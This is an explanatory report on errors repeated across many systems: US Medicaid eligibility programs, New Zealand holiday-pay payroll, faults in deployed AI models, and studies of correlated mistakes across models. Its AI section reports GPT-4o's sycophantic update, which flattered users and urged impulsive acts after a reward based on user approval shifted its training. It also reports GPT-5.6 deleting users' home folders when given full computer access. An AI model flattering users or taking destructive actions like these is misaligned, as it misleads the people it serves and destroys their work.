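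States had to restore coverage back to the date they had ended it and tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered, but they could not undo any harm from missed treatment. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems* reports that an earlier, unrelated error in Tennessee left DiJuana Davis without Medicaid for nearly two months in 2019. Her hospital cancelled two operations, one to prevent pregnancy. She regained coverage but became pregnant before she could rebook, and developed a life-threatening complication.

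Correcting the programs took longer than restoring the coverage. Some states expected to finish within weeks, but New York's staff checked households by hand while contractors worked on a permanent correction planned for early 2024. Some states were still checking by hand in April 2024. *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024) gave states until that date to comply with all the renewal rules, including several others that many of them had broken.

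### Shared code or a shared misreading

Suppose that each of the 51 systems had an independent 5% chance of containing this fault. Two or three would have it, on average, and 29 or 30 would be practically impossible. Either the systems shared code, or something about the rule led many people to the same mistake. (In a well-known 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs also failed together more often than chance predicts.)

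Shared code is a reasonable suspicion because a few companies build most of these systems. The largest is the consulting firm Deloitte. NHeLP, EPIC and Upturn's *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), in which three advocacy groups asked for an investigation of the firm, names 20 states that use it. Healthcare Dive lists the states that reported the household fault in September 2023. Comparing the two lists gives this result:

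| | Reported the fault | Did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Deloitte states named in the complaint | 12 (Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, Kentucky, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Wisconsin) | 8 (Arkansas, Florida, Indiana, Michigan, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas) |
| The other 30 states and the District of Columbia | 18 | 13 |

The shares are almost equal, at 60% of the Deloitte states and 58% of the rest. The comparison is rough because KFF Health News counts 25 states with Deloitte contracts, five more than the complaint lists. If all five had the fault, the shares would be 68% for Deloitte states and 50% for the others, and if none did, 48% and 69%. Sharing a vendor may have mattered somewhat, but at least 13 of the 30 faulty systems belonged to states without Deloitte contracts.

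Other vendors' systems seem to have had the fault too. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* reports that in 2026 Accenture ran Iowa's system, Optum ran Vermont's, and Conduent had contracts in New Jersey and Mississippi. Iowa, Vermont and New Jersey had reported the fault, but Mississippi had not. If these states used the same companies in 2023, the fault appeared in the systems of at least four vendors.

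Even systems with a common origin gave different results. Deloitte built Tennessee's system partly from components of Georgia's, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. Georgia reported the fault and Tennessee did not. Wisconsin's system also had the fault. It started in the 1990s as a transfer from Florida, but Florida told CMS that it tested each person. After decades of changes, the Wisconsin and Florida systems may have little code in common.

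The evidence for a shared misreading is more direct. Illinois officials told GAO they had not understood federal guidance to require a separate test for each person, so the state's system tested households. Illinois is a Deloitte state, but if their account is right, the mistake was in the specification, as in Robodebt, and another vendor would have programmed it too. Medicaid directors in West Virginia and Massachusetts, which are not on the complaint's list of Deloitte states, also said they had not known about the requirement.

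The mistake was easy to make because states may process a whole household's renewals at the same time, and it is a short step from there to deciding them together. Kate McEvoy, who heads the national association of Medicaid directors, wrote that advisory boards including patients had asked states to send each family fewer forms (Mueller, *State, feds differ on explaining why 100,000 Nevadans lost Medicaid coverage*).

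The states and CMS disagreed about who was to blame. CMS (2023) said the systems were "programmed incorrectly", while Nevada said it was responding to "updated guidance". The rule was not new, since the regulation refers to "the individual" and about 20 states had followed it. But McEvoy pointed out that some states had worked with CMS to certify their systems without anyone raising the problem. If CMS had approved a state's system, the state had good reason to think its reading of the rule was right.

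This does not rule out shared code in some states. A vendor could have reused a household test from an earlier project, and finding out would require comparing the programs and their specifications.

### Why CMS could see what each state missed

Each state would have struggled to find the fault on its own. Testers who accepted the household reading would have passed the program, and the wrong removals looked like ordinary ones. In the records, John would have been listed as someone whose family had not returned a form. By September 2023 states had removed more than seven million people. In states with available data, 73% of removals were for procedural reasons like this, according to Healthcare Dive.

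Officials could have exposed the fault by entering Maria and John in both the Illinois system and one that tested each person, because the results for John would have differed. Nobody had a reason to do this, because each state was responsible only for its own residents. The variety of systems protected people in states that had read the rule correctly, but it did not help children in Illinois.

Deloitte also worked with many states, but Kenneth Smith, the executive in charge of this business, told KFF Health News that the systems are custom-built and that the company addresses problems state by state. He has a reason to say this, because the advocacy groups' complaint accuses Deloitte of repeating errors it already knew about. Either way, a correction in one state does not automatically reach the others. The National Health Law Program's *New NHeLP Map Reveals the Private Companies Profiting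 from State Medicaid Eligibility* warns that one state may pay to fix a fault that another has already paid to fix.

CMS dealt with every state, so it could ask them all the same question at once. About three weeks after its letter, it had learned that 30 of their systems were faulty. It could then order every state to stop the removals and withhold federal money from those that refused, whereas the tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging could correct only one debt at a time.

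Yet CMS had overseen these systems for years without noticing the fault. In March 2023 it had required 36 states to work around other breaches of the renewal rules, but McEvoy said that household testing did not come up in that review. CMS's access to every state was of little use until it asked specifically about household testing. It also relied on the states to check their own systems. Texas reported that it tested each person, but GAO describes other errors in the Texas system that caused about 100,000 eligible people to lose coverage.

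CMS has since met vendors as well as states to explain the individual test, and has kept collecting monthly renewal data. It will need to do both because a 2025 law requires states to check the eligibility of millions of adults twice a year from 31 December 2026, which is also the deadline for complying with the old rules. From 2027 many adults must also prove that they work or do a similar activity for 80 hours a month. States and their vendors are programming these requirements at the same time, so the same misreading could again appear in many systems.

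### New Zealand's two measures of a week's pay

The Medicaid rule was simple once someone had pointed it out. New Zealand's Holidays Act 2003 is harder to program even for people who know what it says. It entitles employees to at least four weeks of annual holiday a year, and for each week the employer must pay the greater of two amounts:

- **Ordinary weekly pay** is what the employee receives for an ordinary working week. If the hours vary too much to identify one, the employer takes gross earnings over the last four weeks, subtracts irregular payments and divides by four.
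- **Average weekly earnings** are gross earnings over the last twelve months divided by 52.

Suppose a shop assistant earns NZ$30 an hour. Every year she works 40 hours a week for the busy 26 weeks and 20 hours a week for the other 26. She earns NZ$1,200 in a busy week and NZ$600 in a quiet one, so her average weekly earnings are

(26 × NZ$1,200 + 26 × NZ$600) / 52 = NZ$900.

Her ordinary weekly pay depends on when she takes her holiday:

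| Week of holiday taken | Ordinary weekly pay | Average weekly earnings | Correct holiday pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the quiet period | NZ$600 | NZ$900 | NZ$900 |
| At the end of the busy period | NZ$1,200 | NZ$900 | NZ$1,200 |

A payroll program that always used ordinary weekly pay would underpay her by NZ$300 after the quiet period, and one that always used the average would underpay her by the same amount after the busy period. Because the law requires the greater amount, a program that correctly calculates only one measure can never overpay anyone. For a colleague who works 30 hours every week, both measures come to NZ$900, so a test with a steady worker would not reveal either fault.

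A computer can easily compare two numbers, but deciding what goes into them is harder. A NZ$400 bonus in the last four weeks of the busy period would raise the shop assistant's ordinary weekly pay to NZ$1,300 if the bonus was regular, but leave it at NZ$1,200 if it was not. Someone has to decide whether the bonus was regular, and two careful payroll clerks might disagree.

The Act also measures holidays in weeks, while a payroll program may store them in hours. Four weeks for someone who works 20 hours a week is 80 hours. If she then moves to a 40-hour week, the 80 hours cover only two weeks, although she is still entitled to four.

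### The scale of the underpayments

Health New Zealand, the national health service, took over from 20 separately run district health boards in 2022. It estimated that it had miscalculated leave for about 90,000 current and 130,000 former employees, and paid out around NZ$961 million, according to BusinessNZ's *End of a 20-year headache* (2026). That is an average of about NZ$4,400 per employee.

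Employees would have struggled to find such errors. The shop assistant would need to know about both measures and add up a year of payslips to see that NZ$600 should have been NZ$900. Labour inspectors can demand an employer's wage and leave records and do the calculation themselves. Because they visit many employers, they can also recognise a mistake that recurs. BusinessNZ reports that their investigations between November 2015 and June 2020 led to more than NZ$237 million in repayments at numerous organisations. The Act had been in effect for more than eleven years when that period began.

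BusinessNZ, which represents employers, blames the law. The ministry responsible for the Act, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), largely agrees. It has described parts of the Act as unclear, too complex and "challenging to systematise in payroll systems". MBIE's *What's changing with employment leave?* (2026) attributes widespread breaches in the public and private sectors to employers' difficulty understanding and applying the Act. Payroll providers also found it unclear, according to *Employment Leave Bill passed*, by the law firm Duncan Cotterill.

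An employer that underpays holidays saves money until someone notices, so it has less reason to check its payroll software than it would if the software paid too much. This incentive, unlike the confusing law, helps explain why the errors lasted so long.

The repayment totals do not show which payroll products the employers used, so they are not enough to tell whether faulty code or misread law caused the errors. A popular product would spread one shortcut to all its customers. Different vendors could also take the same shortcut independently, and an employer comparing their products would then find no difference. Buying from a different vendor is a useful safeguard against a programmer's slip, but a much weaker one against misreading a rule that vendors and employers both find hard to interpret.

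### The replacement law

New Zealand employers needed a rule they could apply, so a letter like CMS's would not have been enough. The government introduced a bill to replace the Holidays Act on 9 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Leaving the Holidays Act behind* (2026). Parliament passed it in late July as the Employment Leave Act 2026, which takes effect on 6 August 2028. Until then the old calculations apply, and employers must still repay past underpayments, according to MBIE's *Holidays Act reform*.

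The new law is closer to the way payroll software works. Employees will earn annual and sick leave in hours, in proportion to their standard hours, and employers will use a single hourly rate for all types of leave, according to the New Zealand Government's *Holidays Act headache finally over as leave reform delivered* (2026). Under the new law, the woman who moved from a 20-hour to a 40-hour week would have 80 hours of leave, or two weeks, instead of the four weeks the old Act gave her. For additional and casual hours, employees will receive an extra 12.5% of pay instead of leave. If the shop assistant's standard week is 20 hours, in each busy week she will receive an extra NZ$75 but earn leave on only half of her hours.

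Simpler rules can leave some people with less. The opposition Labour Party says hundreds of thousands of workers will be worse off, according to Waatea News' *New Leave Law Passes as Government Hails Reform* (2026).

Payroll providers have two years to update their products, which EMA's *Holidays Act overhaul finally delivers long-awaited certainty* (2026), a statement from another employers' group, calls essential to avoid repeating the old problems. They will all program the same new text, including a test of whether someone without a fixed work pattern would otherwise have worked on a given day. If a passage is unclear, several of them could make the same error, as several American tax vendors did when Form 8863 changed. MBIE has promised detailed guidance. If it includes worked cases with the correct amounts, as CMS's letter did with Maria and John, every vendor could test its software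 on them before August 2028.

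## Faults in AI models already used by millions

American states and New Zealand employers ran separate systems, so someone had to find and correct the error in each one. The company behind a popular AI model usually runs it for all its users and can change it for everyone within a day or two. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on that month's fault. That is more than 1,700 users for every employee Phoenix was meant to pay.

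### From a prompt to an answer

A typical answer depends on four things:

1. The provider, the company that develops and runs the model, trains it on a vast amount of text and then adjusts it to favour the kinds of answers the provider wants.
2. A product such as ChatGPT adds its own settings and hidden instructions, called the system prompt, to what the user types.
3. Routing software sends the request to one of many servers.
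4. The server calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and picks one partly at random. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

OpenAI's 2025 fault arose in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three faults that year in its routing and on its servers. In 2026, it traced three more to a product's settings and instructions.

### Outages and plausible wrong answers

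On 25 November 2026, some ChatGPT conversations failed for 4 hours and 24 minutes. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) shows that OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the same minute the tracking site first recorded it. The site may have taken its starting time from OpenAI's notice, so some users could have seen errors earlier. OpenAI (2026) reported that in another outage, in February 2026, paying users had conversations fail for about 105 minutes because demand exceeded the capacity of some servers.

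An outage can be costly, but users can see the error and wait or look elsewhere. A plausible wrong answer gives them no reason to do either. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs AI models, calls these failures "loud" and "silent" respectively. In a silent failure, the server reports success and passes every standard health check, but the answer is bad. The catalogue has only three loud entries and two silent ones, and it argues that silent faults are underreported because most operators have no way to notice them.

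Users do report some of these faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studies failures reported by users of open models. About a third of them, 225 cases, involved incoherent, irrelevant or inaccurate text. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in such software. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests. About a fifth of the errors came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic rather than from mistakes in the program's logic.

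### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The company explained a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had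 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can make a model favor flattery. A user describes a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 20% and the main signal 80%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one when the ratings' weight passes 37.5%, even if neither signal contains an error.

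OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none that it required before a launch tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
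- Some expert testers who spent time with the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, though none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just begun using as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test, just as Robodebt's program would have passed any test based on its own specification. The expert testers used a different standard, but they had only their impressions, and the test results were favourable.

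The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

OpenAI had expected the update's effect to be subtle and so had not announced it prominently. A user who noticed more praise than usual might therefore not have known that the model had changed. Withdrawing the update corrected only future answers. Centrelink could recalculate a Robodebt from payslips, but OpenAI could not work out which users had quit a job or sent an angry message because of a reply.

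OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's models had not changed when users began to complain in August 2025. The faults were in the systems that run them. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

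| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; corrected on 4 September, with the last platforms following by 18 September | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation |
| Misconfigured servers with Google chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, errors in code |
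| Software dropped the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, late August to early September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Poorer choices of words or code |

A routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

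The routing was also "sticky", so once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. This meant that the fault affected fewer users but affected each of them more severely. If each message had a separate 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 15% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one misrouted message. If the first message fixed the route for all 20, only 0.8% of conversations would be affected, but every message in them would be misrouted.

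Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English could get a Thai word in the middle of the reply. This was the easiest of the three faults to recognise, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

Before the server picks a token, it narrows the choice to the most likely ones, which together usually make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Anthropic used an approximate method to do this faster, and any mistakes were supposed to affect only the least likely of those tokens. But a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token.

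Suppose a model completing a sentence about Australia's capital gives Canberra a 90% probability, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 3%. If a fault removes Canberra from the list, the server will choose Sydney two times out of three and Melbourne otherwise. The user gets a fluent wrong answer even though the model calculated the right probabilities.

Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024 and worked around it. On 26 August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. Whether the fault appeared depended on conditions unrelated to the user's question, such as how many requests the server was handling together or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could therefore fail once and succeed the next time.

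### What users noticed and the tests missed

By late August developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening the models to save money, which it denied. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. In *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice of 9 September, Anthropic said it had opened an investigation the previous week, about four weeks after the first fault began. It said users' detailed reports had helped isolate the causes.

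The reports had been hard to interpret because they described different symptoms. For about a week, all three faults could affect Sonnet 4. One user might complain of stray Chinese characters and another of forgetful answers, while a third, whose requests went to an unaffected server, had no trouble. Fixing one fault would not have stopped the complaints. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the answers people were complaining about.

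Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small samples also make such a decline hard to detect. If Claude normally gets 10% of test questions wrong, and 30% on the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall error rate only to 10.16%. In a test of 1,000 questions, that means 1.6 extra errors, while the standard deviation is about 9.5. The test would need about 140,000 questions for the expected difference to reach two standard deviations. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, a test of 1,000 questions would have 32 extra errors, enough to stand out, but only if the test questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

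In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn pointed to a different gap, the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time. Such a test can check whether the most probable token is still on the list of candidates, because finding that token is a matter of arithmetic, whereas people may disagree about the best answer to a question. The test could still have missed a fault that appeared only under certain conditions.

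### Goblins in ChatGPT

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI reports tracing an odd habit across several generations of models. It found that after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors and did little harm. Because unusual words are easy to count, OpenAI could track this fault more closely than it could track flattery.

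OpenAI began to look into ChatGPT's verbal habits when users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. The numbers did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until the mentions increased again in GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

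The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers that happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Some of these answers then become examples for further training, which strengthens the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning them. Replacing a model does not remove a fault if its successor has learned it from the same rewards or examples. Similarly, a wrong pay rate in an employee's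 record could pass from Phoenix to Dayforce.

The same wrong action can also recur on separate users' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that this most often happened when users gave Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to change the setting that names the user's home folder to a temporary location, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and added safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Unlike with goblins, a single occurrence could destroy someone's work.

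### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's second set of faults arose in the product around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it traced a month of complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes:

1. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
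2. On 26 March it introduced a fault in how Claude Code stored earlier reasoning, which it corrected on 10 April.
3. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change was a true programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made an earlier edit. To save costs, Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program cleared it at every turn after that. Claude then became increasingly forgetful and repetitive for the rest of the session.

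The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and its context to two Claude models, Opus 4.7 found the error and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers use.

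On 2 April one customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions that documented the decline, according to the blog Rentier Digital. The blog criticises Anthropic for taking three weeks to confirm the problem. Anthropic published its full explanation only on 23 April, but it had reversed the first change and corrected the storage fault within eight days of her report. It added the instruction to keep answers short two weeks after her report.

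### How an AI model differs from a payroll rule

If a payroll program leaves out a night-shift premium, it underpays every nurse on that shift in every pay period. Two nurses can compare payslips, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. An AI model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with random sampling, so a fault may affect only some of the people who ask about the same thing. This limits the damage from some faults. A user who is told that Sydney is Australia's capital might get Canberra on the second try and notice the contradiction. Asking again is much less useful against sycophancy, because the model tends to agree with the user each time.

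Variation also makes faults harder to find and repair. A tester who copied an Oregon customer's software, settings and answers would have reproduced TurboTax's error, but an Anthropic engineer could send a customer's exact prompt and still get a good reply. An operator that underpaid night-shift nurses can search its records for everyone on that shift, but no database field identifies the people a chatbot encouraged in a bad decision.

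Because the provider controls the model, an error can reach users quickly but can also be withdrawn quickly. OpenAI's update reached all of ChatGPT in two days, and the company could withdraw it almost as quickly without asking users to install anything. TurboTax's customers in Oregon, by contrast, had to amend their returns themselves. A gradual release reduces the risk, and a longer gap between Phoenix's two launch waves might have done so. But it only helps if the provider measures the right thing before the wider release. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first and drew the wrong conclusion from the results.

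Many people use a model through another company's product and may not know which model it is. The number of these products a fault reaches depends on where it arises. A fault in the model itself can reach every product that uses that version. Anthropic's routing fault affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but at most 0.18% of those sent through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% of those sent through Google's. The 2026 changes to Claude Code also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents, so they could reach other firms' customers. They did not affect companies that connected to the model directly.

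Products can share a fault even when they run different models. An update to MLX, a code library, broke three programs for running AI models on desktop computers, according to *SiliconBench* (2026). One stopped with an error, another could not be built and the third returned nothing. These failures were obvious, and two of the programs were working again within the same two-week test cycle. If the update had only made the answers slightly worse, each team might have looked for a fault in its own program.

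A payroll calculation has an official correct answer, at least in principle, and CMS could send every state the right result for Maria and John. Many questions that people ask an AI model also have checkable answers, such as a sum or whether a piece of code runs. But no statute specifies how encouraging a model should be about a business plan, and users may prefer the worse reply. The provider has to choose its own standard, and if it chooses badly, its tests will pass the same bad answers that its training rewards.

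## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A taxpayer who doubts one AI model's answer can ask a competitor's model the same question. The second model is a useful check only if it tends to make mistakes on different returns. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement will make an incorrect refund more believable.

### Tax returns prepared by AI

In *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, AI models prepare 55 invented federal tax returns for 2025. The answer key comes from 3,142 rules on 63 tax issues, and an accountant checked every rule against its official source. Each model receives some of the taxpayer's details, a collection of IRS guidance and a blank workbook, and must ask a simulated taxpayer for the remaining details. The taxpayer answers only the exact question asked, so a model that never asks about dental bills may not get that information.

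The test covered nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the most perfect returns, with every checked field correct in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result most often, in 81.8% of cases. These scores are far above the earlier baseline in *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculated 32.35% of 51 fairly simple returns correctly. The two tests score different things, but the newer one is harder in at least one respect, because the 2025 test supplied all the facts the models needed. *TaxCalcBench* also tested models that are now old (two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4).

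In 15–20% of the 2025 cases, the error was only a few dollars. Taxpayers with less than $100,000 of taxable income must look up their tax in an IRS table, but the models often calculated it from the percentage brackets. For a head of household with $26,000, Claude Opus 4 added 10% of the first $16,550 to 12% of the remaining $9,450 and got $2,789. The table gives $2,792 because it lists a single tax for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050, calculated at the midpoint. Any two models that take this shortcut will agree on $2,789, so comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

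DAPLab found that the stronger models' remaining errors are concentrated in a few tax issues. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. But this concentration does not show that different models make the same errors. Two models that each get 11 of the 55 returns wrong could have between 0 and 11 of those returns in common, and only a return-by-return comparison would show how many. Even two models that often get the medical deduction wrong may do so on different taxpayers' returns.

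### Separately written programs

Engineers have tried to protect critical systems from programming errors by having several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected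 if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the same kind of 200-case test. The models included Claude 4.5 and 4.6, several versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and 3, and models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

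To test for independence, let pᵢ be the share of the T inputs on which program i fails. If the N programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)].

The expected number of coincident failures, in which two or more programs fail on the same input, is therefore T(1 − P₀ − P₁). For three programs that each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs, it is about 3.

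By chance alone, the 48 programs would be expected to have 115.36 coincident failures. They had 429, which is 3.7 times as many and 29 standard deviations higher. This comparison understates the overlap because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, raises the expected number. By chance alone, it would fail alongside other programs on about 85 inputs. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the expected number of coincident failures is 2.70, and there were 419.

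Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the program's fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through them. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too large. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a faulty program will wrongly report that the points don't fit. The students' shared mistakes in 1986 also mainly involved geometry.

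Switching to another agent system gave little protection. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. Among pairs of these 21 from different agent systems, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. But the other 27 programs made no errors, including all 11 by OpenAI's Codex that had passed the initial test.

### The same wrong answer

Ron and colleagues counted each output only as right or wrong. But two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, and a user who compares them will notice a problem. Kim and colleagues took every pair of models on two public leaderboards and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions they had both answered incorrectly.

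| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, actual average | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

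Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but on the Helm leaderboard, accuracy mattered much more than sharing a company. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two models are connected. Both models are old, as are most of the others on these leaderboards.

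Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would probably choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same questions. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a user who compares two models' answers gets no warning of an error when both pick the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

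Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, each applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75 to the power of 20) of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been poorly qualified, so their rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, but applying to more firms helped them much less than it would have if the models' rankings had been independent.

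### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a 70% forecast for something that did not happen has an error of 0.7.

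The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation was 0.77, which by the effective-number formula makes the three forecasters equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the average almost unchanged.

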